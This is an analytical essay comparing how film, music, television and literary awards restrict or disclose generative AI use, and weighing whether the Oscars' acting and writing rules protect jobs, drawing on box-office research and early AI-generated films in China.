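The Golden Globes announced AI conditions in May, days after the Academy, according to Gizmodo's *The Golden Globes’ AI Rules Are Way Less Strict Than the Oscars’*. They last updated their rules on July 30 (Golden Globes, 2026). The British film academy, BAFTA (2026), published its current AI clause on July 22.

The timing doesn't show that the Academy influenced the Golden Globes or BAFTA. Gizmodo wrote that the Globes "countered" with their own rules, but both organizations could have been working on the subject for months. BAFTA's right to request information resembles the Academy's, but BAFTA attributed its update to "industry consultation" and did not credit the Academy.

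### Excluding any use of AI

The Nebulas, literary prizes for science fiction and fantasy, have the strictest rule, though it was looser at first. On December 19, 2025, SFWA (2025) announced that it would exclude only works "wholly written" with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Authors who had used one in any other way would have to disclose it when they accepted a nomination, so that voters would know.

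That version lasted less than a day. After two board votes, SFWA's *Amended Rules for the Nebula Awards* (2025) extended the exclusion to works that a language model had written "either wholly or partially". SFWA apologized three days later. Authors must still disclose any use of a language model "at any point during the writing process", but SFWA now disqualifies the work.

This makes mixed works easy to judge, because a novel with one AI-generated page is ineligible however much that page matters. Defining "use" is harder. SFWA's *Advocacy Corner* (2026) lists examples of prohibited uses, such as having AI draft any language or make a passage more aggressive in tone, and of permitted ones, such as using a spelling checker or searching a database. Neither list mentions asking a chatbot for plot ideas. Maya Lind, the invented screenwriter who took one plot turn from a chatbot, would probably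 be eligible for an Oscar, but the Nebula wording appears to exclude her.

Ordinary software is another problem because some spelling, grammar and translation tools now use language models. SFWA plans to publish a guide to common writing tools that explains how much each one relies on these models.

SFWA accepts that it cannot reliably detect AI use, and it relies on authors' good faith. This is a serious weakness, because the rule disqualifies authors who disclose AI use, while those who hide it may keep their nominations. SFWA's procedure is fairer than the Academy's in one respect, because an author can appeal the awards commissioner's decision to a rules committee and then to the board.

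### Requiring a minimum human contribution

The Grammys accept work that contains AI-generated material if the human authorship is "meaningful and more than de minimis". The Recording Academy's *69th Grammy Awards Rules & Guidelines* (2026) define de minimis as "so minor as to merit disregard". The human contribution must also be relevant to the category. For example, a singer's recording of an AI-written song could compete for a performance award but not for a songwriting award.

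Judging each craft separately keeps a machine-made part from disqualifying the whole work. Deciding what counts as "meaningful" is harder. Harvey Mason Jr., the Recording Academy's chief executive, told Variety that the Grammys would not honor "someone who just prompted AI", MyJoyOnline reported. But the written test sets a fairly low minimum, since the human part must be significant but need not outweigh the machine's. A screenwriter who rewrote a quarter of a chatbot's draft might pass that test, although the film Academy could reasonably reject the same script.

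The Actor Awards accept "only human performances" and exclude those "fully generated by artificial intelligence". If AI altered a human performance, SAG-AFTRA's rules for the February 2027 ceremony require the actor to have consented in accordance with the union's contracts. Consent is easier to check than for an Oscar because the contracts specify what a producer must tell the actor. The rules are less clear about a performance that is mostly AI-generated, which is not "fully generated" but may contain little human performance.

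The Golden Globes set a higher minimum for the actor's own contribution. A performance must be "primarily derived from the work of the credited performer", and it is ineligible if AI "replaces or materially determines" the actor's expression, movement or vocal delivery. The rules allow de-aging if the underlying performance remains the actor's own. The performer must also have authorized any use of AI.

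This definition would settle some cases the Academy has left open. Adrien Brody's lightly corrected performance in *The Brutalist* would almost certainly pass, and Val Kilmer's AI-generated role in *As Deep as the Grave* would probably fail.

Two careful committee members could still disagree about how to apply the Globes' wording, because the committee judges an actor's "overall creative contribution" and does not rely on screen time alone. Changing the timing of an actor's smile, for example, might "materially determine" one scene but hardly affect the role as a whole.

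### Requiring disclosure

Golden Globes entrants must describe in their submissions any generative AI used "anywhere in the production of the completed work" and disclose any AI alteration of a credited performer's face or voice. The Academy does not require either disclosure.

Disclosure lets the Globes' eligibility committee check an entry form against later reports, such as a newspaper story about a cloned voice that the producer left out. The committee may reject a form with significant factual errors, and may exclude an entrant who does not answer its questions in time.

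However, a complete disclosure could be very hard to write. A large production may hire a dozen effects companies, and its producers may not know which of them used AI to plan a shot or clean up a background. The word "anywhere" covers an AI-generated shot list as well as an AI-generated leading actor. Careful producers may send long lists of trivial uses, and the committee could miss the important one. The rules also don't guarantee that voters will see the disclosures.

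The Annecy animation festival in France has a 2027 call for projects still in development. Applicants must submit a statement if AI has "a significant impact on the work", according to Zippy Frames' *Next Animation Festivals*. In it, they must justify the use artistically, name the tools, assess the legal issues and consider how AI might change the organization of the work. This should produce more useful answers than a list of every program, but applicants must decide for themselves whether the impact is significant.

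### Leaving it to voters

BAFTA's clause on AI does not exclude any work. BAFTA's awards honor "outstanding human achievement in originating, shaping and realising the final artistic outcome", whatever tools the filmmakers used. BAFTA may request information when the use of AI is relevant and can revoke a nomination if an entrant gave false information.

This approach needs no definition of AI and doesn't become outdated when a new tool appears, but voters may apply quite different standards. BAFTA has one helpful safeguard, which requires members to abstain in the second and third rounds in any category where their knowledge of advances in the craft is out of date. Someone who cannot tell a simulation from a generated shot should therefore not vote on visual effects, although BAFTA relies on members to recognize this themselves.

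The Emmys' statement is even shorter. The Television Academy (2026) reserves the right to "inquire about the use of AI in submissions" and says that recognition remains centered on "human storytelling". The A.V. Club's *The Emmys reserve the right to ask if you used AI* pointed out that the rules do not specify any consequences for using AI. A producer who discloses heavy use of AI therefore cannot predict what will happen.

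Festival selectors make similar judgments when they choose films. In 2024 Annecy selected several works made partly with AI, and some of the audience booed one of them, the music video *Étoile Filante*. The artistic director, Marcel Jean, defended the selection to Screen Daily (2024), saying "it's important to have the conversation about all this." He thought the booing was sad for the people who worked on the video, but the festival would not stop it. An eligibility rule would have avoided the confrontation, but the audience would not have seen the work.

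### Awards with no AI rule

The entry rules for the 2027 Writers Guild Awards do not mention AI. The Writers Guild of America's *Original & Adapted Screenplay Submissions* requires the writer to have written the screenplay under a contract of the guild or one of its affiliates abroad. This is easy to check, but it doesn't rule out AI, because the guild's contract lets a writer use it if the company consents. A script with some dialogue written by a chatbot could therefore be eligible for a guild award but not for an Oscar.

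The contract test also excludes many screenplays for reasons unrelated to AI. AwardsWatch's *‘Sentimental Value,’ ‘Blue Moon,’ ‘Sorry, Baby’ Among Ineligible Screenplays* reports that *Sentimental Value*, *The Secret Agent* and *It Was Just an Accident* were ineligible for the guild's awards for 2025 films because their countries of origin had no affiliated guild. The Academy accepts scripts from anywhere and would lose much of its field if it used this test.

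Reports conflict on whether Cannes restricts AI. Film Stories reported in *Cannes 2026 and the unanswered question about AI in cinema* (2026) that new rules keep filmmakers who use certain kinds of AI out of the competition. Newsday reported in May that Cannes was not banning AI from its selections "for now". The festival's 2026 regulations, *Feature Films in Official Selection*, support Newsday's account, since they contain no rule against AI. Cannes needs such a rule less than the Academy does, because it has sole discretion over which films it invites and can turn down an AI film without one.

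### A film with human voices and generated images

Suppose a person wrote a film's script, actors recorded all the voices, and software generated every image, as in *Gods Don't Give Gifts*. The table shows how such a film would fare at the Oscars and four other awards if it met their ordinary requirements for release and entry.

| Award | Script | Voice roles | Animation award |
|---|---|---|---|
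| Oscars | Eligible | Unclear | Reportedly ineligible |
| Golden Globes | Eligible only if the film can enter a best motion picture category | Ineligible | Ineligible, unless animators controlled the movement |
| BAFTA | Eligible | Eligible | Probably eligible |
| Actor Awards | No award | Eligible if the production meets the union's terms | No award |
| Writers Guild Awards | Eligible only under a guild contract | No award | No award |

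BAFTA is the most welcoming of the five. It defines an animated feature as one that is "primarily animated" and has a significant number of animated major characters, but does not specify who or what must create the movement. It also expressly accepts voice performers in animated films. Voters could still decide that the filmmakers had originated and shaped the film but left software to realize it.

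The Golden Globes are the least open to AI-generated work, although a Gizmodo headline called their AI rules "way less strict" than the Academy's. They define animation as requiring "animator-driven, frame-by-frame techniques", which is much clearer than the Academy's "any human means". They also exclude every role where the actor's face isn't visible, but that rule covers conventional animation too, so it isn't specific to AI.

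The film's script would also be at greater risk at the Globes. Under the Golden Globes rules, a screenplay can compete only if the film itself is eligible and entered for a best motion picture award. The film could enter the drama or comedy category instead of animation, but AI "may not replace the core creative contributions of human talent" there either. If the committee decided that the generated images replaced those contributions, the writer, director and composer could not be nominated, even if a person had written every word of the script. The Academy judges the script separately, which is fairer to the writer.

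It is uncertain whether the film would qualify at Annecy. For its 2026 features, the Annecy Festival (2025) accepted "frame-by-frame" animated works "using any technique". The phrase "frame-by-frame" could exclude the film, as the Academy's older definition might have, but "any technique" could allow it.

The Grammys have no award for animated features, but if the Academy applied their test to animation, the film would have a better chance than under the Academy's own definition. The producers would have to show only that people made a meaningful contribution to the movement, not that people created it. A crew that spent a year correcting gestures and rejecting bad ones could make that argument. Mason's comment suggests that the film would still fail if the crew had only typed prompts and chosen among the results.

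## Whether the rules protect actors and writers

The rules protect the awards better than they protect jobs. The Academy can keep a synthetic performer off the ballot, but it can influence hiring only if producers want nominations enough to pay people for work that AI could do. The rules may also affect what the film industry considers acceptable, which is harder to measure.

### Keeping the awards for human work

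To keep the awards for human work, the Academy must recognize and exclude machine-made entries. It can do this more reliably for acting than for writing, because raw footage is stronger evidence of human work than a finished script is.

Few people benefit directly from the rules, because the four acting awards have twenty nominations a year and the two writing awards have ten. If AI-generated performances or screenplays would otherwise have taken three of those thirty places, three more people would be nominated.

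This is still a reasonable aim for an organization that exists to honor filmmakers. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, has a similar rule for its own awards. Binns and Thomas think it is reasonable to require that humans make the contributions audiences notice most. They say audiences and film professionals broadly support this position, but they cite no survey. Some of the praise NPR found came from commenters on The Shade Room, an Instagram feed about celebrities, who are not a representative sample of either group.

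### What an Oscar is worth to a producer

A producer who replaces a lead actor with a synthetic performer saves the actor's fee but gives up any chance of an acting nomination for that role. The rule gives the producer a financial reason to hire the actor only if the chance of a nomination is worth more than the saving.

The best-known estimate of an Oscar's value comes from *What's an Oscar Worth?* (Nelson and colleagues, 2001), which used weekly box-office data to compare nominated films from 1978 to 1987 with others released in the same weeks. It estimated how much longer a nomination kept a film in American cinemas, how many screens it added and how much more each screen earned. The table rounds the results that Randy Nelson reported in MovieMaker.

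| Award | Extra revenue from a nomination | Further revenue from a win |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting actor or actress | $147,000 | $1.6 million |
| Lead actor or actress | $477,000 | $4.0 million |
| Best Picture | $4.8 million | $12.7 million |

The amounts are in 1997 dollars. A later conversion, quoted in Flavorwire's *How Much Do Movies REALLY Profit from Oscar Nominations and Wins?*, puts the value of a lead acting nomination at about $684,000 in 2012 dollars. The researchers did not estimate the value of a writing award.

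Suppose a producer thinks a lead role has a one-in-ten chance of a nomination, and that one nominee in five wins. On the 1997 figures, the expected gain is about $48,000 from the nomination and $81,000 from the possible win. Together that is roughly $180,000 in 2012 dollars, and cinemas keep part of it. The gain might persuade a producer to cast a human if a synthetic performer would save $50,000, but not if it would save $2 million.

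The table also shows a weakness in the rules. A film with a synthetic lead is still formally eligible for Best Picture, and a nomination for that award was worth about ten times as much as a lead acting nomination. Voters might refuse to nominate the film, but then their attitude, rather than the acting rule, would deter the producer.

More recent research suggests that the benefit varies greatly between films. The film blogger cprfilm, in *Need a quick 2 million?*, compared changes in daily revenue for the 2024 Best Picture nominees with those for other films in cinemas. Over three weeks, nominees earned on average about $2.2 million more than if their revenue had fallen as fast as the other films'. But *American Fiction* accounted for about a third of the $18 million total. *Past Lives* expanded from five cinemas to 188 and gained only about $250,000, while *Poor Things*, already a hit,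 gained almost nothing.

That estimate is rough. The published list of comparison films includes *Inside Out 2* and *Gladiator II*, which opened months after the period studied, so either the list or the data contains mistakes. The blogger also acknowledges that the Golden Globes and other awards affect ticket sales at the same time of year.

The value of a nomination may also have fallen since Nelson's period. Economists Melissa Boyle, Victor Matheson and Lesley Chiou studied films from 1999 to 2011 and found that the boost from a Best Picture nomination dropped significantly after the Academy doubled the number of nominees from five to ten, according to Holy Cross Magazine's *Is an Oscar Best Picture Nomination Worth Less Now*.

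People want Oscars for prestige as well as money. Fortune (2020) quoted a film executive named Sloss as saying the business is not "primarily motivated by financial gain", and noted that some producers value the respect of their peers above any sum. Prestige could therefore make the rules a stronger deterrent than the revenue figures suggest. It probably matters even more to actors and writers. A star who hopes for a nomination now has a good reason to refuse a contract that lets the studio generate half the performance with AI.

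### How few productions have a chance

Most films never come close to a nomination. In *An Oscar nomination earns an extra $2 million*, cprfilm counted 206 Best Picture nominees among 9,036 films shown in American cinemas between 2000 and March 2026, or about 2.3%. Some other films had a chance at an acting or writing award, but even if there had been ten serious contenders for every Best Picture nominee, more than three quarters of the films would have had no realistic chance of an Oscar to lose.

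The incentive may be weak even for films that seek awards. In their paper *Close But No Cigar*, Gabriel Rossman and Oliver Schilke studied 2,919 films released from 1985 to 2009. They scored each film's "Oscar appeal" based on its genre, plot keywords and other traits that had attracted nominations in the past, then compared the scores with financial returns. High-scoring films tended to make money if they were nominated and lose it if they weren't. Overall, they were no more or less profitable than films with little Oscar appeal, according to The Conversation.

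The researchers explain this by comparing seeking an Oscar to buying a lottery ticket. A producer makes a film that suits Academy members better than the mass audience, and cannot recover the cost of doing so if the film isn't nominated. If the average gain from seeking an Oscar only equals that cost, a producer deciding what kind of film to make loses little by not seeking one.

A producer who has chosen to make a serious historical drama faces a different decision. The producer has already given up some popular appeal, and casting a synthetic performer in the lead would make the role ineligible and lose part of the possible reward. The acting rule should therefore work best on prestige films that depend on a celebrated performance, although their producers probably had the least interest in synthetic performers to begin with.

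Nominations also seem to move money between films more than they bring new money into cinemas. cprfilm looked for a sudden change in revenue at 27 nomination announcements and estimated that the nominees' share of the box office rose by 4.1 percentage points. Total revenue rose by an estimated 6.9%, but the margin of error ranged from a 5.4% fall to a 20.7% rise, so the true change could have been zero. A rule that steers nominations toward films with human casts may help those films without giving the industry more to spend on actors.

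### The evidence on jobs

Film workers fear that studios will replace them with AI to cut costs, according to Reuters' *AI actors and writers will be ineligible for Oscars* (2026). Duke University's overview of AI and film production predicts disruption for screenwriters, technical crew and actors. Both give reason to worry, but neither the fear nor the prediction shows how much work has been lost.

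It is too early to measure how the Academy's rules affect employment. The rules are only seven months old, and researchers would also have to separate their effect from the effects of the union contracts and of changes in how many films studios make.

The clearest sign of rapid replacement comes from microdramas, very short serials that people watch on their phones. In China, about 120,000 microdramas came out between January and March 2026, and companies had made more than 95% of them with AI, up from almost none a year earlier, according to figures from the magazine *Caixin* cited in *China's first AI-generated film to get a theatrical release flops* (Ganglani, 2026). Some now cost as little as $3,000.

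Those figures don't show how many actors lost work. At $3,000 each, companies can make thousands of serials that they would never have paid a cast to perform. But some of these serials probably replaced productions that would have employed people. The Academy has no influence over them because a phone serial cannot compete for an Oscar. The same is true of advertisements and television series, where many actors and writers earn their living.

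An award can do little for the people who practice a craft when a new technology replaces their skills. Binns and Thomas describe how Avid Media Composer, an editing program launched in 1989, replaced the cutting and splicing of physical film. Within a few years it had eliminated most of the older editing suites and the skilled jobs that went with them. The Academy gave an Oscar for film editing throughout that period, but the award didn't preserve those jobs.

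The union contracts give actors and writers more practical protection than the Academy's rules. The contracts cover films with no awards prospects and give the unions a way to challenge an employer, while the Academy can only withhold a prize.

### How audiences have responded to AI films

If audiences refuse to pay for AI-generated films, studios will have a much stronger reason to employ people than an award gives them. *Sanxingdui: Future Past*, a science fiction thriller and China's first fully AI-generated feature to reach cinemas, offers some early evidence.

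The film opened on October 23, 2026, with more than 10,000 screenings scheduled for the first day (AFP, *China's first AI film hits cinemas, but ticket sales lag*, 2026). By October 29 it had taken about 1.42 million yuan ($213,000) and was filling only 0.2% of seats (Chen, *Chinese and Elon Musk-linked AI films stumble at box office*, 2026). After three weeks the total was only about 1.8 million yuan ($270,000) (TechSpot, *China's first fully AI-generated movie flops at the box office*, 2026).

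The production company, Bona Film Group, told AFP that the film cost more than 10 million yuan ($1.5 million), while Chen and TechSpot put the budget at tens of millions. Even at the lowest figure, ticket sales covered less than a fifth of the cost.

Audiences rejected this film, but it is less clear why. One cinemagoer complained to Chen about its "AI flavor" and also about its scattered plot, which could cause a film made entirely by people to fail. The whole Chinese market was also weak, with box-office revenue in the first ten months of 2026 down 30% on the previous year.

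Human work doesn't guarantee a better opening. A director and his 60-year-old mother spent five years making the Chinese animated film *Niu Lai*, which sold tickets to just 236 people in its first nine days, according to Newsgd's *Flop to fortune* (2026). The film then became an internet joke and, for some viewers, a lucky charm. Lang (2026), in *China's First AI Feature Flops At The Chinese Box Office*, put its eventual sales at almost $10 million. People may have liked that it was handmade, but most went to see it because it was famous for being bad.

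Chinese viewers don't avoid AI in general. AI-generated short dramas received more than 200 billion views in September on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, AFP reported. Michael Berry, a University of California professor, suggested that people may see AI videos as cheap entertainment for their phones but not worth a cinema ticket. Stanley Rosen, who studies Chinese film at the University of Southern California, told Ganglani that the public is "highly skeptical" about AI in major features. He thought people might still pay for an AI film that matched *Avatar*'s quality.

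These are expert opinions about one film. A better test would be to show the same film to two similar groups and tell only one that AI had made it. Any difference in their ratings would come from the label, not from the plot or the marketing. The difference might shrink as the technology improves and viewers get used to it.

American results will be better evidence about the market the Academy knows best, but *Gods Don't Give Gifts* opened only on December 4. Even if it clearly failed there, producers would learn little about films that use AI less obviously, because viewers can't avoid AI they don't know about. Ben Affleck said he used AI "for lots of things" in his Netflix thriller *Animals*, released in October, but was reluctant to say which, because films are supposed to create an illusion of reality.

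### Workers the acting and writing rules leave out

The acting and writing conditions do nothing directly for effects artists, editors, composers or sound crews.

Binns and Thomas object that public debate has focused on generated faces and voices, while AI is mostly used for other tasks, such as first-pass editing, audio repair and visual effects. They think its most widespread use may be in dubbing and subtitling for foreign audiences, for which there is no Oscar. Translators and dubbing actors could lose a great deal of work without any effect on a film's awards.

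Even if excluding every film that uses AI for these jobs would be impractical, the Academy could still require, as it does for acting, that a person demonstrably did the work for which they are nominated. A composer who used AI would then have to show what they had composed.

If the reported ruling on *Gods Don't Give Gifts* stands, animators are better protected than effects artists, because the definition of animation requires "human means". That may discourage a studio from generating an entire film with AI if it hopes to enter the film for the animation award, but it won't stop the studio from generating backgrounds and employing fewer people to paint them.

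### The objection that the rules penalize small teams

AI filmmakers such as Zack London, the director of *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, see generative AI as a new tool that makes ambitious films affordable. On this view, the Academy is protecting established professionals from newcomers who use a cheaper method.

This criticism is fair when an award excludes a film because of how its makers produced the images, but it is weaker against the acting and writing conditions. A small team can write its own script for almost nothing and enter it for a writing award, even if software generated every frame. The acting rule is a greater burden because the team must find people to perform, but a film with no performers has no obvious claim to an acting award.

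Not all of the first AI features were small projects. Nearly 100 people worked on *Sanxingdui* for more than two years, according to AFP, while two people made *Niu Lai* on virtually no budget. Costs may fall quickly, as they have for microdramas, and two filmmakers might soon generate a polished feature in a few months, which the rules would already let them enter for Best Picture.

Bona's Jiang Defu defended *Sanxingdui* as "the first to be tested by the audience", a test that doesn't depend on the Academy. A film that is ineligible for an acting award can still find financing, cinemas and viewers, so the rules penalize experiments much less than a legal ban would.

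### Whether the rules can change what studios consider acceptable

The Academy could also influence studios with no nomination at stake. If its members treat synthetic acting as something less than acting, other filmmakers might agree, and producers might avoid it to protect their reputations.

Research on prizes gives some support for this. Rossman and Schilke argue in *Close But No Cigar* that prizes "can also subtly redefine what excellence means", and that producers imitate the visible traits of past winners. Producers can usually see that a performance is human, but they can't tell from a winning screenplay whether its writer used a chatbot.

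The similar conditions at other awards are poor evidence of the Academy's influence, since all the organizations may be responding to the same pressure from actors and writers.

Companies already committed to AI have continued much as before. Particle6 began developing Tilly Norwood's feature two months after the Academy's announcement, and ABC News reported in December that the makers of *As Deep as the Grave* had released a new clip of the AI-generated Val Kilmer. This is weak evidence against a wider effect, because these companies get much of their publicity from using AI. There would be better evidence of a wider effect if a conventional studio dropped a planned synthetic role, or if financiers demanded a human cast in a film with no awards prospects.

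The Academy set conditions only for acting and writing, which may encourage producers to think that replacing people in other crafts is acceptable. Binns and Thomas note in their headline that most mainstream films already use AI and that the new Oscar rules won't stop this. A studio could follow every condition, advertise its human cast and screenwriter, and still use software to do work that once employed dozens of artists.
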